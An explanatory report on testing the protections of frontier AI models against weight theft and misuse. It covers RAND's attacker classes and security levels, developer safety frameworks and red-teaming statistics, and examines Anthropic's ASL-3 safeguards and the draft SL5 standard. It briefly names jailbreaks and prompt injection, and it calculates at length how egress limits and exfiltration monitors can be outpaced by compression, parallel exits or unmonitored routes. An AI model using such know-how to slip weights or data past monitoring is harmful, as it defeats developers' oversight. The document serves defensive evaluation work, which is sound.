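# Testing the security of AI models against attack and unauthorised access as their capability grows

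## What is tested, against whom, and how capability tiers are set

Security testing of AI models means attacking or inspecting the protections around a model to see whether they hold. These protections are meant to stop thieves from copying the model and users from getting help that its developer intended to withhold, for example with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Both dangers grow as models become more capable, and since 2023 the developers of frontier models (the most capable of their time) have published policies in which they promise stronger protection for stronger models. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve of these policies, known as frontier safety frameworks. Eleven include promises to protect the model from theft, and nine set capability thresholds.

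If a stronger model needs stronger protection, there must also be a way to tell whether that protection works. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of the developer Anthropic, argued that the danger of misuse depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. A developer that reports no break-ins has not shown that its protection works, because nobody may have tried to break in, or somebody may have succeeded unnoticed. Choosing a test requires knowing what the developer is protecting, which attackers it expects and how much protection it has promised.

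### Weights, service and facility

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on other computers without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. Running a stolen copy also costs far less than training a model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a working copy to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words). A leak cannot be undone, and RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly.

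The model in service is the running model that customers reach through an app or a programming interface. Its protection can fail even if no one steals the weights. A user may find a jailbreak, an input that makes the model give help its safeguards should block. An outsider may gain access to an account with privileges reserved for vetted users. A web page that the model reads may contain hidden instructions that make the model act against its user, a technique known as prompt injection. The developer can often fix such a failure by closing an account or retraining a filter, but cannot take back help already given.

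The facility is the building, the machines in it and the people with access to both. Its security fails when an intruder reaches the servers, somebody plants a device, or an outsider eavesdrops. The facility matters mainly because access to it can lead to the model weights, and RAND treats it that way, but testers still have to try to get in to find out whether its physical security works.

Evidence about one of these does not apply to the others. RAND's security levels, which many developers cite, cover only the theft of weights. The study excluded misuse through a legitimate interface and attacks on a model's integrity or availability. A developer could therefore meet the highest level and still run a service that any patient user can jailbreak.

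### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker each should stop. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme from model weights to research know-how and reprinted the attacker definitions unchanged.

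| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Starting position | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person with some professional expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | SL1 |
| OC2, professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure, no access | SL2 |
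| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure but no access; the insider has significant access | SL3 |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | SL4 |
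| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

The classes are cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do whatever an OC3 operation can. They mark unevenly spaced points on a continuum. The budget grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5, so a developer whose defences are just sufficient against OC4 is still far from being able to withstand OC5. According to RAND, the top cyber-capable nations can each mount OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, while OC5 covers the handful of operations that a state cares about most.

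OC3 includes both a disgruntled researcher with a valid login and a criminal gang without one. They have little in common as attackers, but RAND grouped them because a robust defence against either costs about the same. If a team of hired outsiders fails to break in, it has tested only part of SL3, because it has not tested the defences against insiders.

No security level is defined as stopping every attack. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the class of attacker its level covers, or most of that class's operations. The wording is weaker at SL5, where a system "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

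RAND also described a benchmark for each level, a list of measures that experts considered the minimum for meeting its goal. SL1 amounts to ordinary commercial security. At SL2 an organisation applies good industry practice everywhere and keeps the weights on servers, never on staff laptops. SL3 lets authorised people work with the weights only through narrow software interfaces that make copying hard, and adds a programme against insider threats. SL4 moves the critical protections into hardware. These include egress limits, which cap how fast data can leave the protected network so that terabytes of weights cannot be copied out quickly. At SL5 the weights sit on a completely isolated network except when in production use. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, and RAND expects more demanding testing at each step from SL2. In 2024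 RAND judged that SL5 would require further development and probably help from national security agencies. Other researchers have since drafted a standard for it.

How to test a developer's security depends on whether it has promised to implement RAND's benchmark measures or to meet the security goal. An inspector can check the measures off a list. The goal is to withstand a class of attacker, and having every measure in place would be only indirect evidence of that. RAND called its benchmarks neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime.

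### The 38 attack vectors and their scores

To decide which measures belong at which level, RAND's researchers listed 38 attack vectors, in nine categories, that someone might use to get at the weights. They included a vector if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported uses that had never become public.

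| Category | Vectors | Examples | Spread of expert opinion on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Known but unpatched flaws; flaws the vendor has not discovered | Small |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff; exposed passwords | Small |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws in authentication | Small |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Misconfiguration; less secure copies of the weights | Small |
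| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Imitating a model from its answers; flaws in machine-learning software | Experts agreed that they were very unsure |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Eavesdropping; reading a machine's stray emissions | Large |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices; armed break-in; military takeover | Large |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised suppliers or software components | Large |
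| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery; extortion; placing a job candidate | Large |

RAND then scored each vector for each attacker class from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score reflects roughly how likely a single operation by the most capable kind of actor in the class is to carry out the attack. It takes into account whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker would think the cost and risk worthwhile. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them.

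The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with SL1 protection, plus any specific defence that a given attack vector has to defeat. The scores therefore indicate which attacks a state could mount against an ordinarily protected firm, but not the probability that a state would defeat a system built to SL4, which a developer claiming SL4 would need to know.

RAND based its scores on the judgments of 32 experts: 6 government security officials, 6 people from the information security industry, 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies (8 of them in security), 4 independent AI experts who had earlier worked at such companies, and 2 specialists in insider threats. RAND interviewed them for estimates, sent tentative scores back for correction, and held workshops where they could argue face to face. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attack vectors. Some gave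 ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so RAND described the final scores as a "center of mass" of opinion rather than as averages. It overrode an expert only where existing evidence contradicted the claim, for instance where someone called an attack infeasible for a class of attacker that had already carried it out.

The researchers first used a fixed rule to turn scores into levels. If a class scored above 1 on a vector, that class could plausibly use it, and the countermeasure went into the lowest level at which this was so. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so a company can ignore them only if it worries about criminals but not states. The researchers then adjusted the benchmarks in further rounds with the experts, without a formula.

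The best-supported part of RAND's study is the historical record showing that most of these attacks happen. The boundaries of the classes, the scores and the contents of each benchmark rest on expert judgement. Experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about the benchmarks for SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about SL4 and SL5, where the stakes are highest. Some thought that the SL3 measures would already stop everybody, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND did not test the levels by building a system to one of them and attacking it. It also gave reasons to expect that the scores are too low. More skilled intruders usually stay hidden for years, and many national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

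### How developers tie capability tiers to safeguards

A capability tier is a band of model ability that triggers a given level of protection. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe this link as an if-then rule. If an indicator of risk, such as a model's score on a test of how much it can help with weapons, passes its threshold, then an indicator of control, which measures how well the safeguards work, has to pass a threshold as well. A developer needs both measurements to apply the rule.

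The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as quoted by METR, has two capability tiers, High and Critical. High covers models that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means giving meaningful help to a novice who wants to create a known threat. Critical covers qualitatively new dangers, such as a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel agent. OpenAI promises robust safeguards before it deploys a High model and appropriate security controls while it develops one. For a Critical model, it promises safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework after its model Astra came near the Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,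 from November 2026, arranges the protections by stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and defences against misuse at scale after release.

Anthropic's policy began in September 2023 as an if-then rule. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first edition paired capability levels with sets of required mitigations, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and that Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, is organised around a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains detailed safety goals, and a series of Risk Reports, which Anthropic says quantify risk across all its deployed models and which have provision for external review. The ASLs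 now appear in an appendix of notes. Anthropic still has capability thresholds, including one for novel chemical and biological weapons that it revised in May. Testers could previously ask whether the controls for a given ASL were in place, but much now depends on whether the reasoning in a Risk Report is sound.

Google DeepMind connects its tiers to RAND's scheme more directly than the other two companies do. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends a security level for each of its Critical Capability Levels. These are the points at which a model without mitigations could pose a heightened risk of severe harm.

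| Critical Capability Level | Recommended security | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help for actors with low to medium resources towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | SL2+ | A leak could do great damage, but the actors who gain most are unlikely to pose an OC3-level threat of theft |
| Help with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | States might want the model, but automated defence and social adaptation make the cost of higher security hard to justify |
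| Manipulation of beliefs and behaviour at scale (exploratory) | SL2+ | Harm comes more slowly and social defences can work |
| Substantial acceleration of AI progress | SL3 | A thief could move on to more powerful models, though the acceleration comes from whole systems and workflows more than from weights alone |
| Full automation of any Google team that works on improving AI capabilities, at comparable cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more powerful and possibly catastrophic capabilities |

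SL2+ is the company's own addition. It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2 baseline. These may include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and red-teaming that imitates advanced adversaries. When Google DeepMind refers to RAND's levels, it means the goals and expressly excludes the benchmark measures.

The reasons in the table determine what a successful test would prove. For biological and similar weapons, Google DeepMind relies on the end user's limited resources when choosing a security level, which assumes that the people who would misuse the model are roughly the same as those who would steal it. But a capable gang or a state could steal the weights, and if the weights then leaked, a poorly resourced actor would have them without having stolen anything. Google DeepMind itself lists leaks among the dangers. For cyber capability,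 the company names well-resourced states as possible thieves but chooses a level that is not designed to stop them, because it judges that a higher level would harm innovation too much. That may be a reasonable trade, but passing a test at SL2+ would not show whether a state could steal the model.

The framework also lets Google DeepMind accept a lower security level than it recommends. The company may do so if it judges the security adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models, or if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. It describes SL4 for full research automation as something the whole field must take on. For safeguards on the model in service, a model at a Critical Capability Level requires a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough in its setting. For the security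 of the weights, the company says that Google's infrastructure undergoes penetration tests and other assessments, but it doesn't state which attacker the testers imitate.

Loose wording of this kind is common. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would tolerate. The study predates the 2026 editions, and it graded the written frameworks, which may differ from what companies do. The vagueness the researchers criticised still matters for testing, because no test result can show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate" security.

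### Kinds of test

One example of a safeguard is requiring two people to approve any access to a model's weights. This is a form of access control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may do what with the model. Anthropic listed a version of it among its planned controls in 2024. People can check this safeguard in several ways, and the result of one check cannot substitute for the result of another.

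In a control review, reviewers compare each safeguard with its specification, checking whether the rule exists, whether the software enforces it, and whether it covers all the servers it should. They can check hundreds of controls this way and learn whether the developer built what it said it would, but the review doesn't show whether an attacker could get past those controls.

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined system and list its weaknesses. The testers would attack the approval software itself, looking for a flaw that lets one person act as two people. Their findings depend on the scope the client sets, but an attacker can also go outside that scope.

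In red-teaming, a team imitates a particular kind of attacker and tries to obtain the model's weights by any route that attacker might take, within agreed limits. If a forgotten copy sits on a research server that requires no approval, the team takes that copy and never touches the approval software. The exercise also shows whether the defenders notice. In an assumed breach, the client gives the team initial access, such as an employee's credentials, and the team measures how much further it can get.

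In a bug bounty, a developer pays outsiders for weaknesses they report. This shows the developer what many different people can find for a given reward under given rules, but the developer can't direct where they look, and a lack of reports may only mean that the reward was too small. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it might one day have to stop attackers more sophisticated than any it could simulate with its bounty and other red-teaming. It set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match its hundreds of bounty participants combined. In October it said it had met this goal, after a comparison on its biological weapons classifiers, the separate models that block harmful inputs and outputs.

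An audit checks whether a developer has kept a stated security promise. The auditor, preferably someone independent of the developer, compares the promise with the approval records, the penetration testers' report, and the list of weaknesses and the dates they were fixed. An audit need not involve any attacks. Its conclusion is only as reliable as the criteria the auditor applies and the records the auditor is allowed to see.

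### What a test without a successful attack proves

The more times a red team tries and fails, the stronger the evidence that attacks rarely succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with the same unknown probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate compatible with n failures at the usual 95% standard, which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, this is close to 3/n for more than a few dozen attempts. If the true rate were higher than this limit, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would have been more than 95%.

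The upper bound on the true success rate is 45% after 5 failures, just under 10% after 30, and about 1% after 300. Even a 1% rate may be too high, because a developer facing 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one succeeding. RAND makes the same reservation about its feasibility scores, which refer to a single operation.

Testers can easily make 300 attempts against a model in service, since they can send prompts by the thousand. For theft of the weights, the cost depends on the attacker. At RAND's budget ceilings, 300 full operations would cost $300,000 at OC1, $300 million at OC3 and $3 billion at OC4. The OC4 operations would also take 30,000 working years, so nobody will establish by repeated trials that a system stops 99% of state operations. At the upper levels, evaluators have to combine a handful of tests with argument and expert judgement.

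The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble future attacks. Ten members of one team who share training and tools also share blind spots, so their ten failures are weaker evidence than ten independent ones. Thousands of variations on one jailbreak may provide little more evidence than a single trial. A real attacker looks for a method that works, perhaps one that nobody outside his agency has heard of, rather than picking at random from the tester's list. The 3/n bound therefore holds only for attacks like those tried.

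Assumed-breach tests let testers learn more from a small number of attempts. If a thief has to gain a foothold and then get from the foothold to the weights, testers can examine the two steps separately. Thirty failed attempts at each step put an upper limit of about 10% on each success rate, and so about 1% on the chance of passing both. This takes 60 attempts instead of 300, though confidence drops to roughly 90% because either limit may be wrong. Multiplying the limits works only if every route to the weights passes through both steps. RAND warns that separate vectors often act as independent paths, and gives the example of a second, less secure copy of the weights, which lets a thief avoid both steps.

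## Anthropic's assessment of its protection against theft of model weights

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under the ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of protections than it had applied to any earlier model. Part of the standard aims to prevent misuse of the running model, mainly by filtering what users ask and what the model answers. The other part, the ASL-3 security standard, aims to prevent theft of the weights.

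Anthropic's policy required both parts of the standard for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on tests of such abilities. Anthropic could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold, so it activated the standard as a precaution. It said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

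### What Anthropic claimed and what it published

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The policy specifies which attackers count, and its summary describes them as non-state. It sets no limit on how many attacks may succeed before protection stops being high, so a tester has no figure to compare a result with.

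| Attackers | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate espionage teams | Nearly all | About ten groups with state-level resources that can build new attacks on flaws unknown to the vendor |
| States | Broad, untargeted attacks with known methods | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically |
| Insiders | "Basic" insiders, who have no access to systems that process the weights | "Sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it for a limited time, and insiders working for a state |

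Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it activated the standard. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. RAND's OC3 class includes an insider with significant access, so a company could meet the ASL-3 standard and still fall short of RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the reasons for the exclusion in its record of changes. It states that the weapons scenarios behind ASL-3 involve many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights add little to that risk. The argument is reasonable for an employee who decides to steal the weights, but a criminal gang that takes over the same employee's account has the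 same access, and the standard is meant to protect against such gangs.

The policy also set out the evidence Anthropic needed. Anthropic had to map the threats to the weights, adopt controls in line with industry frameworks, document how its partners' data centres met the same criteria, and develop plans for audits. It expected those plans to include independent validation of its threat modelling, an audit of a sample of controls to see whether they worked in practice, and periodic, broad tests by independent red-teamers of recognised skill. Because the policy required plans for these checks, Anthropic could release a model before all of them were done. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether the evidence was good enough.

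Anthropic published the list of attackers, six routes they might take, and a description of its main controls, which were among more than 100 new ones. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related tasks, just above the bottom of the 5–10% range it had expected in its policy. It named four certifications that had required audits, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001. These cover how a company manages information security in general and don't require anyone to try to take the weights. Anthropic also said that outside auditors had suggested important improvements to its initial design and that red team exercises had helped it find oversights. It did not publish the suggestions, the oversights, the results of any attack or the number of exceptions to its controls. Outsiders can therefore check whether the design is sensible, but they have to trust Anthropic that it works.

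### Two-party authorisation, allowlisting and change management

An employee who needs access to the weights has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A thief who has taken over one account should not be able to use it to reach the weights.

An assumed-breach test that starts from one employee's laptop and login suits this control well. The red team should record whether one person can control both sides of an approval, whether expired permissions stop working, and whether automated accounts can read the weights without approval. The weakest point may be the approver, who could accept a plausible request from a colleague on a busy day. Testers can measure this by planting requests that approvers ought to refuse. If approvers refuse all 60 planted requests, the 3/n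 rule puts the true rate of wrongful approval below 5%, provided that the requests resemble those a real thief would write.

Software allowlisting means that staff computers run only programs that the company has approved. Anthropic says that this control, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A tester can check how complete the coverage is by putting harmless unapproved programs on a random sample of machines and counting how many run and how many raise an alarm. This check is useful because Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to its controls among its unfinished work. The tester would learn little about a skilled intruder, who can work with approved programs, such as the programming tools that researchers use every day. To test for that, the red team should start on a machine where the allowlist works perfectly and see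 how far it gets with the software already there.

Change management, the set of rules for altering code, guards against a thief who tampers with the software around the weights. For code repositories that contain weights or security infrastructure, Anthropic requires extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures, and designated owners for critical parts. It also uses Claude to help review routine changes. Testers can use an authorised account to submit changes that would weaken a protection, remove them before they do harm, and record what share the reviewers catch. They should report the figure for Claude's reviews separately, because a disguised change that gets past a model once may get past it every time, while human reviewers vary in what they overlook.

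### Egress limits and their arithmetic

Egress limits slow the copying of weights by a thief who has got past the other controls, which gives defenders time to notice. Anthropic called its limits preliminary but expected the cap to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It has published neither the cap nor the size of its models, so any estimate of how long copying would take has to use assumed figures.

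Copying out a model with N parameters stored at b bytes each takes T = N × b / r seconds at a rate of r bytes per second. One trillion parameters at one byte each make 1 terabyte (TB), which takes about 11.6 days to copy at 1 megabyte per second (MB/s) and about 3.2 years at 10 kilobytes per second (kB/s). If defenders have an independent chance d of noticing the theft each day, the chance that it goes unnoticed throughout is (1 − d)^T, with T in days. With d at 20%, an 11.6-day theft has about a 7.5% chance of going unnoticed. The table varies these assumptions, with a cap of 1 MB/s at each exit except in the second row.

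| Case | Time to leave | Chance of going unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 TB through one exit | 11.6 days | 7.5% |
| 1 TB through one exit capped at 10 kB/s | 3.2 years | Practically zero |
| Weights compressed to half a byte per parameter | 5.8 days | 27% |
| 1 TB through four exits, with a 20% daily chance of detection overall | 2.9 days | 52% |
| Compressed weights through the same four exits | 1.4 days | 72% |
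| 1 TB through one exit, but the monitors are blind to one route in ten | 11.6 days | 17% |

Compression helps a thief of model weights because a model stored less precisely usually still works, though somewhat worse, and a thief who wants one dangerous ability doesn't need a perfect copy.

Using four exits instead of one lets the thief finish four times sooner. But if each exit has its own monitor, with its own 20% chance of catching the theft each day, the thief also faces four times as many monitors, and the chance of escape stays at 7.5%. It rises to 52% only if the exits share one monitor or their monitors all tend to fail together.

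Correlated failures also undermine the most reassuring row of the table. For a theft lasting 3.2 years, the formula gives the thief a chance of success with more than a hundred zeros after the decimal point. This number is not credible because it assumes that the defenders get a fresh, independent chance to detect the theft every day. Software that misses a certain kind of traffic one day will miss it the next. If the monitors cannot detect traffic on one route in ten and the thief picks a route at random, no cap on the monitored routes can reduce the thief's chance of success below 10%. A thief who has studied the network would probably have a higher chance, because they would not pick at random.

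The defenders also need time to react. If they take two days to cut the connection after an alarm, the alarm has to come within the first 9.6 days, and there is a 12% chance that it comes too late. The thief can stay well below the egress limit to look less suspicious, but taking ten times as long helps only if it lowers the daily chance of detection from 20% to less than about 2.2%. The limit doesn't stop somebody from carrying a drive out of the building, and it has to be high enough for a model in service to send answers to its customers.

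A red team can replace most of these assumptions with measurements. It would place a dummy file in the secure environment, as large and as hard to compress as the real weights, and try to move it out without warning the defenders. The team should measure:

- the highest total rate it can sustain over all exits together, compared with the cap on paper
- the time until the first alarm, and from the alarm until the connection closes
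- the amount of data that has left by then
- how these figures differ between routes, since thirty runs through one exit test only one monitor.

Anthropic's own researchers would also have to supply the size of the smallest compressed version of the model that keeps its dangerous abilities, because that size determines how much data a thief has to transfer.

### The dispute over insiders and cloud providers

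Customers can use Claude through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so copies of the weights are stored in those companies' data centres. Habryka's *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, posted on the forum LessWrong later in 2025, argued that this probably put Anthropic in breach of its own policy, which requires protection against corporate espionage teams. A senior executive at one of the three companies could order such a team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the servers, and it is very hard to stop people with that access from reading a running machine's memory.

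Habryka thought such a theft unlikely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He objected that Anthropic had promised to protect against a class of attackers, whether or not they were motivated to attack.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, with no exceptions for the cloud. He could not discuss specific partners. When Habryka asked whether this held even against a provider's top executives, Clinton pointed to the May amendment that excluded sophisticated insiders. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, agreed that the scenario was out of scope. He doubted that these companies had teams whose job was to steal from partners, and said that at this level of capability he mainly worried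 about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work for Anthropic. He estimated that on the wider reading the policy excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, where he had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. The confusion turned out to come from the policy's definition of a sophisticated insider, which is based on access to *systems that process* the weights and would cover a technician who services the servers. Karnofsky had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and even after asking around he was not sure why the policy used the other wording. In his view, partner staff who had physical access to the machines but not that authorisation were in scope. His impression was that Anthropic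 was highly protected against them, though he said the matter was not his to decide.

Karnofsky's reading makes Anthropic's claim stronger than the policy's wording does, and easier to test. A red team with a data-centre technician's physical access to a server running a dummy model could try to read the weights. Nobody in the exchange cited such a test on the servers that run Claude. One commenter pointed to a review by the security firm NCC Group, which found no gaps in Amazon's claim that its staff cannot reach customers' data on its servers. Habryka thought current data-centre hardware would still not withstand a capable team with unlimited physical access. A test in one cloud would also not cover the other two. Anthropic listed the controls it required of partners, including insider-threat protections and penetration testing, but published no results from them.

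### What the 2026 rewrite changed

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it removed the security standard that listed attackers and the evidence required. In Version 3.4, it instead promises to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons. It may change the details as long as the measures stay at least as robust. Anthropic asks less of the industry at the same tier, recommending precautions against opportunistic theft.

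The larger change is in protection against theft by states. Version 2.2 required at least an ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop state-level thieves, for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. If Anthropic could not put required security in place, even through interim measures, it had to delete the weights. Version 3.4 lists this kind of protection, "roughly in line with RAND SL4", among its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic's own plan includes researching unconventional defences against the best-resourced attackers and logging all critical development work, with AI searching the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) records that two research projects on unconventional defences had begun by April. The public version leaves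 out some details to avoid helping attackers.

Anthropic's reason for the change is that if one developer stops on its own, those with the weakest protections set the pace. It also found lists of controls for future models too rigid. Both points have some merit, but the change means that Anthropic now has no unconditional commitment to stop a state from stealing its weights, so a red team has no such commitment to test.

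Verification also changed, with no direct counterpart to the sampling audit and independent red-teaming that Version 2.2 called for. In Risk Reports due every three to six months, Anthropic must describe its safeguards, discuss how effective they are and report noteworthy departures from earlier descriptions. An outside review is compulsory only when a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one. The reviewers must know how to evaluate dangerous capabilities, but the policy doesn't require experience in breaking into networks. A separate outside review, roughly once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures and expressly excludes substantive outcomes.

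Outside review can still produce criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined the part of the February 2026 Risk Report on the automation of research, with access to unpublished material, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding of very low risk. Anthropic gave model weight security less than a page in the report's chapter on known chemical and biological weapons.

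Sampling audits can find gaps in a safeguard's coverage, such as one that occurred in Anthropic's protections against misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the ASL-3 filters did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic had described the filters accurately, but they did not cover this route, and a security commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had not spotted the gap earlier. Two-party authorisation could fail in the same way if a server were overlooked. An auditor who checks randomly chosen systems has a fair chance of finding such a gap if it is widespread, but a poor chance if it affects a single machine among thousands.

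### The record of weight theft

No developer had publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights by October 2026. The one or two irreversible leaks that RAND counted date from 2024 or earlier. Later thefts may have gone unnoticed, since copying weights leaves the original in place and the owner would probably learn of the theft only from an alarm, a log or an informant. An owner who finds out may also keep quiet. In its June 2026 proposal for regulating advanced AI, Anthropic (2026) listed the unauthorised copying of a covered model's weights out of a developer's systems as a "Critical Safety Incident", whether or not anyone has used the copy to do harm.

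## The draft Security Level 5 standard and the testing of physical safeguards

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard did not cover states that target the company, and the dispute over its cloud partners ended without a published test of what a technician with server access could do. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) deals with both. The SL5 Task Force, a project of a US non-profit organisation, finished the first version in March and published it as a paper in May. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group has about 50 participants, including decision-makers at AI developers, chip providers and data centre operators. The group wants US developers to be able to activate SL5 within three to six months of deciding to.

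The attacker in the draft standard is RAND's OC5, a state operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. Testers cannot fully imitate such an operation, but they can examine the safeguards one at a time.

### The form of the draft and why it starts with buildings

The draft is an overlay, a set of additions to SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. Many of the catalogue's controls contain blanks for each organisation to fill in. One, for example, requires two people to approve certain actions but lets the organisation decide which. The Task Force reprints NIST's wording and adds that for any operation on the weights, at least one of the two must be a specially vetted custodian. In all, it adds to 43 controls in 10 families. Eleven concern systems and communications, nine the supply chain and five purchasing. Only three are in the physical family,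 but a separate chapter covers the construction of the building.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) supports the use of overlays. It found that none of the widely used standards it examined was designed for data centres that train frontier models. These standards include SOC 2 and ISO 27001, under which Anthropic holds certifications. Many of their controls still apply, but outside classified environments the standards rarely require adequate protection against signals leaking from equipment.

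An overlay also leaves the organisation to choose any value that neither NIST nor the overlay sets. NIST's control against exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of data out of a network, requires tests but lets the organisation decide how often to run them, and the Task Force does not set a frequency. A developer could therefore comply by testing every week or once every three years.

The first version covers only measures that take years to prepare, and later versions are meant to add the remaining controls. The Task Force argues that developers have to start now for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. A company can't quickly rebuild the walls of a working data centre, and it needs time to build up a vetted workforce. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design for manufacture.

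Under the draft, any machine with network access to protected information must be in a Red Zone, an area built to the US intelligence agencies' rules for rooms where staff handle secret material. The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, isolated networks that each fit inside a single facility. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, which is a stricter version of Anthropic's egress limits. The Task Force has not yet set the rate.

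### Entry, escorts and staff vetting

Entry controls keep intruders away from the servers, where they could plant a device or remove a drive. Every entrance to a Red Zone has two interlocking doors, identity checks by more than one method, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. Testers can have people try to follow an employee in or use a colleague's credentials, and count how many get through. They should vary the entrance, the time of day and the guards on duty.

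The intelligence agencies' rules also require guards to respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the secret material is locked in approved containers, and within 5 minutes if it is in the open. A server running a model has the weights in its memory, so the 5-minute limit seems more appropriate. Testers can measure the response time with unannounced drills.

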